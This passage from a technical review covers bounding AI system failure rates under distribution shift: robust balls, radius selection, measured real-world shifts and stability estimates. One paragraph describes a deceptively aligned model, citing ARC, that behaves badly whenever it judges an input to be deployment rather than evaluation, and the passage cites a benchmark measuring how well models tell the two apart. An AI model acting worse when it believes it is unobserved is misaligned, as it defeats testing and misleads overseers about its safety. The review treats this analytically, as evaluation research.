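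The worst shift is hard to find exactly, so Thams and colleagues approximate the average loss by a quadratic function of the numbers that describe the shift, and maximise that function. They tested this on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, using 31 numbers to describe changes in how attributes such as baldness, age and lipstick occur together. On average, the shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. One typical shift, which raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% among other changes, lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

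The usual alternative, searching with reweighted test data, found milder shifts and estimated accuracy under them at 82.1%, when it was actually 88.9%. For the shifts that the quadratic method found, its estimate averaged 86.3%, slightly below the true accuracy. This is reassuring for small shifts, but the method only approximates the loss and doesn't guarantee a bound, since the true loss can rise faster than the quadratic. Thams and colleagues bound the approximation error, but their bound depends on how the loss behaves under the shifted distributions.

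### Using unlabelled inputs from deployment

A tester who has inputs from deployment, but not the correct answers, can estimate the likelihood ratio by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from test inputs. The estimate may be inaccurate, so Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, rely only on how it ranks inputs. They assume that the true likelihood ratio never falls as the estimated ratio rises, and search for the worst case among the distributions in a KL ball that satisfy this. They also assume that the correct answers for a given input don't change.

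Gui and colleagues prove that this search is almost as easy as the original one. The tester first uses isotonic regression to replace the losses with the closest values that never fall as the estimated ratio rises, then applies the usual worst-case formula to these smoothed losses to get the answer.

Suppose a system has a nominal failure rate of 1%, and a classifier sorts the test inputs into two groups. The system fails on 5% of the first group, which is the 10% of inputs that look most like deployment, and on 0.56% of the rest. At a KL radius of 0.1, limiting the adversary to changing the groups' shares lowers the worst-case failure rate from 8.1% to 1.7%, which it reaches by raising the first group's share from 10% to about 26%. If the system failed no more often on the inputs that look like deployment than on the others, the smoothed loss would be the same for every input and the bound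 would equal the nominal rate.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on a wine dataset, using data on white wines to set prediction intervals for the quality of red wines, with a target of 90% coverage. Standard intervals fell short of the target, as did intervals that relied on a likelihood ratio estimated from 50 wines of each colour. The full KL ball gave extremely wide intervals, with coverage close to 100% even at radii below 0.1. Adding the ordering assumption brought coverage to about 90% without making the intervals much wider, although the assumption was only approximately true. In a synthetic test where the estimated ratio came from the wrong type of model, coverage was slightly above 90% and the intervals were about as narrow as those based on the true ratio.

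*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) reweights the test examples to match unlabelled deployment inputs. It then puts a ball only around the distribution of correct answers given the input, since unlabelled data can't reveal a change in that distribution. The two-coin formula applies to each input separately. Because the worst-case rate is a concave function of the nominal rate, putting the reweighted failure rate into the formula bounds the overall rate.

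Handling shifts in the inputs and in the answers separately can give a much tighter bound when most of the shift is in the inputs. Suppose the nominal failure rate is 1%, and reweighting for the new inputs raises it to 2%. The inputs have shifted by a KL divergence of 0.5, and the answers to any given input have shifted by at most 0.01. A single ball covering both shifts needs a radius of 0.51 and allows a failure rate of up to 22%. Starting from the reweighted 2% and using a ball of radius 0.01 for the answers alone lowers the bound to 4.3%.

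Ai and Ren found a similar contrast in simulations with 50 features. Their method achieved almost exactly the target coverage of 90% when they gave it the true radius for the answers, 0.01. The joint-ball method of Cauchois and colleagues often produced infinitely wide intervals, because its radius also had to include the shift in the inputs, which had a KL divergence of 0.64 in the hardest setting. At that radius, 90% coverage requires a nominal failure rate of about 6 in 100,000, which takes about 17,000 calibration examples, and each run had only 1,000.

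They also tried three datasets based on real studies, with a target of 80%. In one, they calibrated income predictions on people in New York and applied them in South Dakota. Another concerned the effect of a school programme and used partly simulated outcomes. The third concerned people's willingness to share headlines about COVID-19. On all three, reweighting alone missed the target, so the answers had shifted as well as the inputs. The joint ball was far too cautious, while Ai and Ren's method came close to the target over a wide range of radii.

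The method assumes that the answers shift by at most the radius for every input, not just on average. It also needs accurate weights, which are hard to estimate when the inputs have many features. A second version is less sensitive to errors in the weights, because its own error depends on the product of those errors and the errors in a model of the scores. When an input fully determines the correct answer, a KL ball around the answers contains no shift, whatever its radius. The bound then reduces to plain reweighting and doesn't cover any change in the answers.

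### Shifts among clients or sites

A developer who has test results from many sites, such as hospitals or groups of users, can treat each site as a single unit. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) assumes that the tested sites are a random sample from a population of sites, each with its own input distribution. The ball then surrounds the population of sites. An f-divergence ball allows changes in how common each type of site is, while a Wasserstein ball also allows new types. With an f-divergence ball, the sites need to report only their average losses, so they can keep their data private.

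With a KL ball around the mix of sites, the adversary can change how much weight each site gets but can't single out the inputs within a site that the system gets wrong. If every site in the population has a failure rate between 1% and 3%, no mix of sites can have an average failure rate above 3%. This bound can be much tighter than one from a ball around the pooled inputs, but it assumes that each type of site keeps its own input distribution.

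The sample size is now the number of sites, which is usually small. Najafi and colleagues first bound the share of sites with a failure rate above any chosen level, without allowing for shift. Suppose 100 hospitals each report 10,000 results, and 4 of them have measured failure rates of 3% or more. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 24% of all hospitals have true failure rates of 5% or more. About 20 percentage points of that bound are an allowance for having only 100 hospitals, and more results per hospital would not reduce it. With 1,000 hospitals, the allowance would be 7 points. If the population of hospitals can shift within a KL radius of 0.1, the usual two-coin formula raises the bound from 24% to 45%.

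### When the restriction is wrong

Each of these restrictions tightens the bound by adding an assumption, and the bound can fail if that assumption is false. In the example with young and old patients, suppose the system moves to a hospital with the same ages and the same testing policy. Its older patients more often have a condition that the data don't record, and the failure rate for untested old patients rises from 4% to 8%. The overall failure rate becomes 5.1%, above the 4.5% bound, which assumes that only test ordering shifts. The unrestricted bound of 7% still holds, because no input has become more than twice as common.

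Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case can be overly optimistic and misleading if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes. Some assumptions about the shift can be checked with unlabelled data from deployment, which can show whether ages have changed or whether doctors order more tests. Checking whether the system has started to fail more often on the same kind of patient takes labelled cases. Restricting the shifts also doesn't make up for missing data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that records from an emergency department can't reliably show how a model would do in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in the emergency department.

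A tester can limit the danger by reporting the restricted and unrestricted bounds together, at the same subsample size. In the example, a user who sees both 4.5% and 7% can tell how much the assumption that only test ordering changed lowers the bound.

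## How large real shifts are and what bounds they imply

A certificate covers a deployment only if its radius is at least the distance between the test inputs and the deployment inputs. Researchers have measured such distances between regions, schools and groups of users, and between evaluation prompts and real conversations. Many of the measured shifts are so large that any unrestricted ball containing them allows very high failure rates. Where researchers also measured failure rates after a shift, the rates usually rose much less than the bounds allow.

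### Why the distance is hard to estimate

When inputs rarely repeat, two distributions can't be reliably compared by counting how often each input occurs in a sample from each. If a tester splits 10,000 different prompts into two random halves, the halves have no prompt in common. The counts then give a total variation of 1 and an infinite KL divergence, even though both halves come from the same source.

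Grouping similar inputs helps only if there are few groups. Suppose inputs fall into 1,000 equally common groups, and a tester draws two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution. Chance differences in the counts alone produce an estimated total variation of about 0.52, although the true value is zero. Using fewer groups reduces this noise but hides any shift within a group.

KL and chi-square divergences also depend heavily on inputs that a sample may miss. Both are infinite if deployment includes a kind of input that testing could never produce. If that kind makes up one deployment input in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 deployment inputs has a 37% chance of containing none. Wasserstein distance stays finite in such cases, but with d continuous features, its sampling error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size. With ten features, halving the error can take about 1,000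 times as many inputs.

One can avoid counting by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart, as Ai and Ren do to reweight their test examples. If the samples are equally large, the likelihood ratio of an input is the predicted probability that it came from deployment divided by the predicted probability that it came from testing. The average logarithm of this ratio over deployment inputs estimates the KL divergence. The method is most fragile where the ratio is large, because raising the predicted probability of deployment from 99% to 99.9% raises the ratio from 99 to 999. Errors of this size are easy to make with data like Ai and Ren's income data, which had 76 columns and only 2,000 people from each state in each run.

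*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates of *mutual information* for eight tabular datasets, which show how badly estimation can go wrong. Mutual information measures how much knowing the environment, such as the region or school, reveals about the data. With two equally large environments, it equals the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, an f-divergence that compares each distribution with an even mixture of the two and ranges from 0 to ln 2, about 0.69.

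One of the estimated quantities is how much the environment reveals about the correct answer once the inputs are known. For a yes-or-no answer this cannot exceed ln 2 either, but seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. The estimates also give inconsistent totals for the shift in inputs and answers. The shift in inputs plus the shift in answers given the inputs should equal the shift in answers plus the shift in inputs given the answers, but for data on hospital readmissions the first sum is 2.13 and the second is 0.175. The estimates hardly varied between random subsets of 40,000 records, so repeating the calculation would not have revealed the problem.

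### What a classifier can show

Even if the distance is too hard to estimate, a classifier can prove that it is at least a certain size. Let B be the set of inputs that the classifier labels as deployment. Its *balanced accuracy* a is the average of its accuracy on deployment inputs, Q(B), and its accuracy on test inputs, 1 − P(B). Rearranging gives Q(B) − P(B) = 2a − 1. Total variation is the largest such gap over all sets of inputs, so:

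> TV(Q, P) ≥ 2a − 1

A balanced accuracy of 90% therefore means the total variation is at least 0.8. Any total variation certificate that covers this deployment has to allow a failure rate of at least 80%, even if the system never failed a test. The tester should measure accuracy on inputs that the classifier did not see in training and subtract an allowance for sampling error.

The same labels give lower bounds on the other divergences, because the classifier turns each input into one of two outcomes and so the two-coin relation applies. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, the KL divergence is at least 1.76, the chi-square divergence at least 7.1 and the squared Hellinger distance at least 0.4, and some inputs are at least 9 times as probable in deployment. If it is right only 60% of the time on both, the bounds are 0.081, 0.17, 0.020 and 1.5 respectively.

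The table applies the worst-case failure rate formulas to these minimum radii. Each entry is the lowest value a certificate of that type could have while still covering the deployment.

| Ball | 60% accuracy, p = 10% | 60%, p = 1% | 60%, p = 1 in 10,000 | 90% accuracy, p = 10% | 90%, p = 1% | 90%, p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 30% | 21% | 20% | 90% | 81% | 80% |
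| Squared Hellinger | 25% | 8.8% | 4.4% | 90% | 73% | 65% |
| KL | 24% | 7.1% | 1.9% | 90% | 53% | 25% |
| Chi-square | 22% | 5.1% | 0.42% | 90% | 28% | 2.7% |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 15% | 1.5% | 0.015% | 90% | 9% | 0.09% |

When a classifier can barely tell shifted inputs from test inputs, every ball may still give an informative bound for common failures. At 90% accuracy, no ball gives an informative bound for a system that fails on 10% of test inputs. For rare failures, only the chi-square ball and the likelihood-ratio cap can give low bounds, and only if the true divergence is close to the minimum consistent with the classifier's accuracy, which a classifier can't show. The true chi-square divergence could be 1,000 or infinite, and a classifier that does no better than guessing may have missed the difference.

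A shift can also be large without affecting the failure rate. Suppose the only difference between test and real prompts is that every test prompt ends with a full stop and no real prompt does. A classifier can then tell them apart every time, and the total variation distance is 1, but a system unaffected by the full stop will fail equally often on both.

### Evaluation prompts and real conversations

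Language models can act as the classifier. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript was an evaluation, and the transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to an evaluation. The AUC, the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random deployment transcript, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

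AUC is not balanced accuracy, so 2a − 1 does not apply, but a similar argument does. If the total variation is t, the share of evaluation transcripts above any cutoff can exceed the share of deployment transcripts above it by at most t. This limits the AUC to 1 − (1 − t)²/2, which gives:

> TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))

The measured AUCs therefore imply lower bounds on the total variation of 0.31 to 0.53. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which the AUC reached 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. An AUC of 0.95 implies a total variation of at least 0.68.

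Differences between test prompts and real prompts account for only part of this distance. Agent transcripts made up 24% of the evaluation set and 44% of the deployment set, which alone gives a total variation of 0.20. The transcripts also include the models' replies. Every judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, and in a controlled comparison, which model wrote a deployment transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues correct for this only partly, so their AUCs give an approximate limit on the distance between transcripts, and the inputs alone may be closer.

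Simulated users, which developers use to test chatbots in long conversations, are even easier to tell apart from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) trained a linear classifier on numerical summaries of user behaviour. Its accuracy ranged from 94.7% for coding conversations simulated by GPT-5.4 to 99.6% for writing conversations simulated by a small Qwen model. If real and simulated users were equally common in the data, the total variation between them was at least 0.89 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. A total variation certificate based on tests with these simulators would be vacuous.

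Other measurements of text show large shifts but don't convert into a divergence. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared English prompts from WildChat in 192 settings, with 1,000 prompts on each side. They used MAUVE, a score based on numerical representations of the texts, where values closer to 0 mean a larger shift. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo.

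*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The paper concludes only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, since they could still be close to what real attackers send. A system tested on harmful prompts will probably fail less often on ordinary traffic, however far that traffic is from the test prompts.

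The table lists the measurements. Its combined figure for inputs and answers is the sum of Reddy and colleagues' estimates of the shift in answers and the shift in inputs given the answers, which avoids the impossible values.

| Data | Quantity | Estimator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tabular datasets, across environments | Shift in inputs | Mutual information | 0.022 to 0.306 |
| The same datasets | Shift in inputs and answers | Sum of two mutual-information estimates | 0.080 to 0.643 |
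| Evaluation and deployment transcripts | Total variation, lower limit | 12 language models as classifiers | 0.31 to 0.53 |
| Real and simulated users | Total variation, lower limit if equally common | Linear classifier | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| WildChat prompts from different times | MAUVE | Numerical representations of prompts | 0.54 on average |
| WildChat prompts from different places | MAUVE | Numerical representations of prompts | 0.05 on average |
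| AdvBench and HarmBench against real queries | Average similarity | Word frequencies and numerical representations | 0.055 to 0.057, against 0.18 to 0.19 within benchmarks |

### Bounds compared with observed failure rates

The tabular datasets allow a direct comparison because other researchers measured how much accuracy fell on the same data. Reddy and colleagues took their eight datasets and the splits between environments from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), which assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a shift such as a new region or type of patient. In that benchmark, the accuracy of well-tuned standard models fell by 1.25 to 34.49 percentage points.

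The next table compares the observed rise in the failure rate with the largest rise that a Jensen-Shannon ball of the measured size allows. The comparison assumes a failure rate of 15% before the shift and two equally large environments, matching the ones between which accuracy fell. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, a standard model's failure rate averaged 14.8% across the eight datasets before the shift and 23.0% after it. The last column gives the worst-case rate for a system that fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs before the shift.

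| Dataset | What differs | Measured divergence | Observed rise, points | Largest rise allowed, points | Bound for p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 0.080 | 4.5 | 37 | 21% |
| Unemployment | Education | 0.136 | 1.3 | 50 | 34% |
| Food stamps | Region | 0.156 | 2.4 | 53 | 38% |
| Hospital readmission | Source of admission | 0.175 | 5.9 | 57 | 42% |
| Income | Region | 0.243 | 1.3 | 67 | 55% |
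| Hypertension | Body mass index | 0.273 | 4.4 | 70 | 60% |
| ASSISTments (pupils' answers) | School | 0.553 | 34.5 | 85 | 92% |
| Public health insurance | Disability | 0.643 | 14.5 | 85 | 98% |

Every observed rise in failure rate is well within the bound. For most datasets, the bound allows a rise 8 to 50 times the observed one, and for ASSISTments about 2.5 times. On the income data, an adversary could have caused the observed rise with a divergence of about 0.00015, roughly 1/1,600 of the measured divergence. Almost all of the measured shift was in things that did not affect the failure rate.

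For common failures, the smaller shifts still give bounds below 100%. On the diabetes data, a system with a nominal failure rate of 15% can reach at most 52%. If the correct answers for given inputs had not changed, the total divergence would equal the input shift of 0.022, and the bound would fall to 33%.

For rare failures, the Jensen-Shannon bounds are useless at these distances because the ball, like total variation and Hellinger balls, includes distributions with entirely new inputs. A chi-square ball or a cap on the likelihood ratio might give a tighter bound, but the measured divergences don't show how large either radius would need to be. If the records included the variable that separates the environments, such as the region, no record could occur in both environments, and the chi-square divergence would be infinite.

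The size of the divergence is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. The income data shifted three times as far as the diabetes data, but accuracy fell by less than a third as much. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the fall in accuracy and either the shift in inputs or the shift in answers given the inputs. The fall correlated more strongly, at 0.71, with the change in how common each answer was. This change and the accuracy before the shift together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift.

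These figures cover only tasks on which accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. They leave out harmless shifts, so the typical real shift may do even less damage than they suggest.

### Why ordinary shifts do less damage than the worst case

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) compared worst-case bounds with outcomes on a larger scale. They used two projects in which research groups around the world repeated the same psychology experiments, giving 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the size of an effect at one site from the recorded characteristics of its participants and the results at the other site.

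The 95% prediction intervals that adjusted only for differences in recorded characteristics, such as age, gender and education, contained the effect at the second site too rarely, so something else had shifted as well. Jin and colleagues then put a KL ball around the distribution of outcomes for people with the same characteristics. They set its radius to the 99th percentile of the divergences measured between sites, to leave out extreme estimates. The resulting worst-case intervals reached 95% coverage but were much wider than necessary, and allowing for error in estimating the radius would have widened them further. A user also could not have calculated them in advance, because the radius depended on outcomes from the sites whose results the intervals were supposed to predict.

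The shifts looked random rather than adversarial. Jin and colleagues measured the shifts in standard deviations and found that, in nearly all cases, outcomes shifted no more than recorded characteristics did. Intervals based on this pattern were much shorter than the worst-case intervals and reached the 95% target for most of the experiments.

To explain the pattern, they model a shift by dividing the possible inputs into M equally probable pieces and multiplying each piece's probability by an independent random factor. Some pieces that contain failures become more common and others less common, so their effects on the failure rate mostly cancel out.

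If the random factors produce a chi-square divergence of ρ, the worst-case shift of that size raises the failure rate from p by √(ρp(1 − p)). When failures are spread over many pieces, cancelling makes the typical random change smaller by a factor of √M, where M is the number of pieces. With a divergence of 1, a nominal failure rate of 1% and 10,000 pieces, the worst-case rate is 11%, but a random shift of the same size typically changes the rate by only about 0.1 percentage points in either direction.

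The cancelling stops when all the failures are in a single piece, as in the earlier example where they were all in one language. If a system fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs, all of one kind, its failure rate rises and falls with the share of that kind of input. At a divergence of 1, the rate could easily double. The worst case is still far higher, at about 1%, but a tester can no longer expect the rate to stay almost the same.

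Data from an older population can therefore be useful even if a formal bound based on it would be vacuous. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would behave better, and the predictions were right 63.9% of the time. Recent production data gave more accurate predictions. Restricting the ball can also bring the bound much closer to the actual outcome, as it did in the hospital study.

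### When the next shift is unlike the last

Jin and colleagues apply their results only to settings like their own, where every site tried to follow the same procedure. They would not expect the random model to hold if one study recruited students and the next recruited only middle-aged people. A product launch in a new country may be closer to that case than to a repeated experiment.

Past shifts can be a misleading guide to future ones. A developer who had compared WildChat prompts only over time would have seen much smaller shifts than those between places. Seegmiller and Preum also trained models on prompts from one population, tested them on another, and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of models trained on the second population. The models trained on the first population lost 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the populations were different groups of users. This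 suggests that the kind of shift matters a great deal, although these percentages are not failure rates, since a model can lose a comparison by a small margin.

In the TableShift benchmark, moving to new schools lowered accuracy on the ASSISTments task by 34.5 points, while accuracy on the other 14 tasks never fell by more than 22.6. Even if the next shift were drawn at random from the same population as 15 earlier ones, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that it would lower accuracy more than any of them did. The next shift may also come from a different population.

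The worst case is most realistic for a system like the deceptively aligned model that ARC describes. Suppose such a model correctly classifies 90% of test inputs and 90% of deployment inputs, and behaves badly whenever it classifies an input as deployment. It would then fail on 10% of test inputs and 90% of deployment inputs, and 90% is also the figure in the classifier table for all five balls. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can distinguish tests from deployment, not whether they act on the distinction.

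## Ways to choose the radius

If a system fails on 1 in 10,000 test inputs, a KL radius of 0.1 bounds its failure rate under shift at 2.3%, and a radius of 0.001 bounds it at 0.08%. Each bound is valid for its radius, but the mathematics doesn't determine which radius fits a given deployment. Someone has to choose it using data about past shifts, data from the deployment itself, or judgement.

### Radii that cover sampling error

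Most published formulas for a Wasserstein radius address a different problem, namely how far a sample may lie from the distribution that produced it. The ball surrounds the sample, and the radius is just large enough for the ball to contain P with, say, 95% probability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proposed such a radius in 2018, using a theorem by Fournier and Guillin. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, restates it for a large sample of n inputs with d features:

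> ρ = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/max(d, 2))

Here β is the permitted probability that the ball does not contain P. A tester rarely knows the constants c₁ and c₂, which depend on d and on the tails of P. These tails must be light.

With n samples and one or two features, the radius shrinks like 1/√n. With d > 2 features, it shrinks like n^(−1/d). Some language models represent a text as 768 numbers. At d = 768, a million samples reduce n^(−1/d) only from 1 to about 0.98, and halving the radius would take 2^768 (about 10^231) times as many samples. The radius shrinks so slowly because, in a space this large, a new input is almost always far from every tested one.

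A tester evaluating a fixed system can avoid this problem, because a confidence limit on the nominal failure rate covers the same sampling error in any dimension. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) do something similar for training in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. They bound the error in average losses instead of the distance between distributions, and their sampling error shrinks like 1/√n.

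The *bootstrap* avoids the unknown constants. The tester draws many new samples from the test set with replacement, measures how far each one lies from the test set, and uses a high percentile of these distances as the radius. But the new samples reuse the tested inputs, so they may lie much closer to the test set than P does. In Guo's simulations of a stock-ordering problem, balls with bootstrap radii and a 95% target contained the true distribution in 91.1% of tasks. In simulated portfolios of five assets, with 25 observations per task, the balls contained it in none of the 4,000 tasks.

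None of these radii measures how far the inputs will shift. Suppose a formula gives a radius of 0.2 degrees for 100 scanned forms, and a new scanner adds 0.1 degrees to every tilt. The ball happens to contain the shifted distribution. With 10,000 forms, the radius falls to 0.02 degrees and the ball no longer contains it. Li and colleagues therefore describe radii that shrink with sample size as a tool against overfitting, not a way to handle shifts of meaningful size.

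### Radii learned from past shifts

A tester who has measured earlier shifts can use their sizes to choose the radius. If the next shift is exchangeable with T past shifts, it is no larger than the k-th smallest of them with probability at least k/(T + 1). Setting the radius to the largest of 19 past shifts therefore gives 95% coverage, and 99% coverage requires 99 past shifts.

Guo extends this idea by letting the radius vary with the task. One model predicts the distribution at the centre of the ball. A second model predicts how far the true distribution will lie from that centre, using features such as the sample size and recent volatility. Guo then measures how much each true distance exceeded its prediction on separate calibration tasks, and adds a high quantile of these errors to the radius for the next task.

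In the stock-ordering problem, the corrected radii contained the true distribution in 95.5% of 25,000 tasks, and the uncorrected radii did so in 95.6%. However, coverage for particular combinations of demand pattern and sample size ranged from 84% to 98%, because the guarantee applies only to the average over tasks. The correction mattered more for the simulated portfolios, where it raised coverage from 80.9% to 95.3%. Guo had to approximate the distances there, and in a check on ten cases the approximation was off by 25% on average.

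The method did much worse when the new tasks differed from the calibration tasks. The table shows how often the ball contained the true distribution for two versions of the method, again with approximate distances and a 95% target. One version centred the ball on past data, and the other predicted the centre from current conditions.

| Test tasks | Centre from past data | Predicted centre |
|---|---|---|
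| Conditions like those in calibration | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| Unusually low conditions | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Unusually high conditions | 95.5% | 76.2% |
| Wrong type of prediction model | 68.9% | 19.4% |

Users can also adjust the radius as new results arrive. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 time points with abrupt and gradual changes, a ball with a fixed radius contained the true distribution 59.3% of the time. An adaptive rule that widened the ball after misses raised this to 94.9%, but took 123 observations to recover from the abrupt change. This approach suits users who can tolerate some failures while the radius adjusts.

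Guo also tried the methods on real returns from 49 industry portfolios and a group of exchange-traded funds. Only 12 past tasks were available for calibration, too few for 95% coverage, so the corrected radius was infinite. Guo makes no claim about coverage on the real data, because nobody knows the true distribution of returns at any given time and later returns are only a noisy substitute for it.

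Two other methods rely on regular feedback. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains the radius to match a high quantile of past forecast errors, then adjusts it to improve decisions. After that adjustment it may no longer match the quantile. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) rescales a baseline radius using results from past months. It calls this an empirical tuning rule, and notes that the measure of misfit behind the baseline is not a confidence bound. (The method of Cauchois and colleagues, which looks for groups with poor coverage in existing data, needs no past shifts.)

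*Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) sets a radius without measuring any distances. It considers cases that each have their own distribution, such as patients who respond differently to a treatment for unrecorded reasons. More data improves the estimate of the average distribution but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the next patient's distribution. The method starts from a conformal region that new outcomes fall outside with probability at most γ, on average over patients. By Markov's inequality, at most a share α of patients can have a probability above γ/α of an outcome outside that region.

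The same argument applies to failure rates across sites. If new hospitals have an average failure rate of at most 1%, at most one in ten can have a failure rate above 10%. The user chooses what share of hospitals to cover, which fixes the radius. The argument still assumes that the next hospital comes from the same population as the earlier ones.

### Radii from unlabelled deployment inputs

Once a system or a pilot has received real inputs, a tester can estimate their distance from the test inputs without knowing the correct answers. The radius is that estimate plus an allowance for sampling error.

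This works best with a few simple features. For a single feature, such as page tilt, the Wasserstein distance between two samples of equal size is the average gap between values of the same rank after sorting both samples. A few thousand forms from each source are enough to estimate it to within a few hundredths of a degree. Total variation is also easy to estimate for categories. With ten languages and 10,000 deployment inputs, adding 0.03 to the measured total variation gives a 95% upper limit, provided the tester knows the language shares in the reference distribution.

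Choosing a radius is harder for whole texts and images, because the radius has to be an upper limit on the distance and a classifier gives only a lower limit. Changes in the correct answers need a separate allowance, as in Ai and Ren's method. The measured distance applies only to the period in which the tester collected the inputs.

Reducing the inputs to a single distance also discards useful information. If deployment logs show that one language has become much more common, the tester can reweight the test results directly instead of bounding the effect. So a ball is most useful for changes the tester can't see in the logs.

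Yu and colleagues survey methods that predict performance from unlabelled inputs, using the model's confidence, the distance between the two sets of inputs in the model's internal representation, or the agreement between models. These methods give predictions instead of bounds, but a predicted failure rate above the certificate would suggest that the radius is too small.

### Expert judgement about named changes

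If there is nothing to measure before deployment, an expert can list the changes that seem likely, put a limit on each and convert the limits into a distance. Suppose long prompts may rise from 10% to 20% of traffic, and prompts in other languages from 20% to 30%. These changes have KL divergences of 0.044 and 0.028. If prompt length and language are independent both before and after the shift, and nothing else changes, the total divergence is 0.073.

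With a nominal failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a KL ball of this radius gives a certificate of 1.7%. But the named changes can raise the failure rate to at most 0.03%, because even the prompts that increase most, long ones in other languages, become only three times as common. The certificate is almost 60 times higher because the radius measures the size of the shift but not its direction. An expert who can name the changes should therefore use a likelihood-ratio cap of 3 or let only the named variables shift.

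Li and colleagues conclude that, for decisions made under shift, setting the radius to the size of the shift gives the better guarantee when someone knows that size but not the direction. Specifying a tolerable loss instead of a radius can be better when they know the direction but greatly underestimate the size.

An expert might also judge a radius by its effect on ordinary events, but this judgment can be misleading. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from power-system planning. With three ordinary demand levels, a Wasserstein radius of 0.15 raises the probability of the highest level from 33% to 63%. With an added extreme event that has a probability of 1%, the same radius raises that probability to 8.5%. The planned extra capacity then rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the most the example allows. Adding a KL penalty to the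 distance lowers the extreme event's worst-case probability to 4.8%.

As with any restriction on the ball, the most serious risk is that the list omits something, such as a use of the system that nobody foresaw.

### The smallest shift that makes performance unacceptable

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that people usually can't reason in units of distribution shift. They can more easily say what loss they would tolerate. The *stability* of a system is the size of the smallest shift that raises its average loss to an unacceptable level y:

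> stability = minimum of KL(Q‖P) over all Q with E_Q[ℓ] ≥ y

As with the worst-case loss, a dual formula replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number:

> stability = maximum over λ ≥ 0 of { λy − ln E_P[e^(λℓ)] }

Any λ gives a valid lower bound on the shift, and the best λ gives the exact value. Namkoong and colleagues compute the plug-in estimate by solving this dual numerically with the test inputs in place of P.

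For yes-or-no failures, the two-coin relation gives the stability directly. Suppose the nominal failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the user can't accept 1 in 1,000. The stability is

> 0.001 ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014

This is a very small shift. Increasing a group's share of traffic from 50% to 52.6% has the same KL divergence. That change would not raise the failure rate tenfold, because no input would become much more common. A shift with this divergence raises the failure rate tenfold only if it goes entirely into making failing inputs more common.

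The stability also bounds the probability that m independent tests show an average loss of y or more by chance. By a standard result on large deviations, this probability is at most e^(−m × stability). For this system, the probability that 10,000 tests show a failure rate of 0.1% or more is below one in a million.

If the test inputs contain no failures, the estimated stability is infinite, even if the sample is small. Using an upper confidence limit on the failure rate p, instead of the estimate, avoids this. If a system passes all 10,000 tests, the 95% upper limit on p is 0.03%, and the stability for an unacceptable rate of 0.1% is at least 0.0005.

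Unbounded losses are harder to handle. Namkoong and colleagues study losses whose tails fall roughly like e^(−σℓ), with a second number α, between 0.5 and 1, describing the tail's shape. Apart from logarithmic factors, the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n if σy is below 2α, and like n^(−α/(σy)) if it is above. With σ = 1 and α = 0.9, the 1/√n rate holds up to y = 1.8. At y = 3.6, halving the error takes 16 times as many tests instead of 4. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can do better across this class, because when y is high, the quantity being estimated depends on losses so large that a sample may not contain them. If σ is unknown, the error may shrink no faster than 1/ln n.

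### Tests of the stability measure

Namkoong and colleagues first compared rules for ordering jobs in a queue. A neural network trained on simulated traffic had an average cost of 1,869, slightly better than a simple classical rule's 1,904. They set the unacceptable cost at about twice the network's average. The classical rule had a stability of 0.236, the network 0.225, and serving jobs in order of arrival 0.108. The small gap between the top two grew at higher cost levels. The classical rule also held up better in simulations with five specific shifts, such as a surge in arrivals or a slowdown in service.

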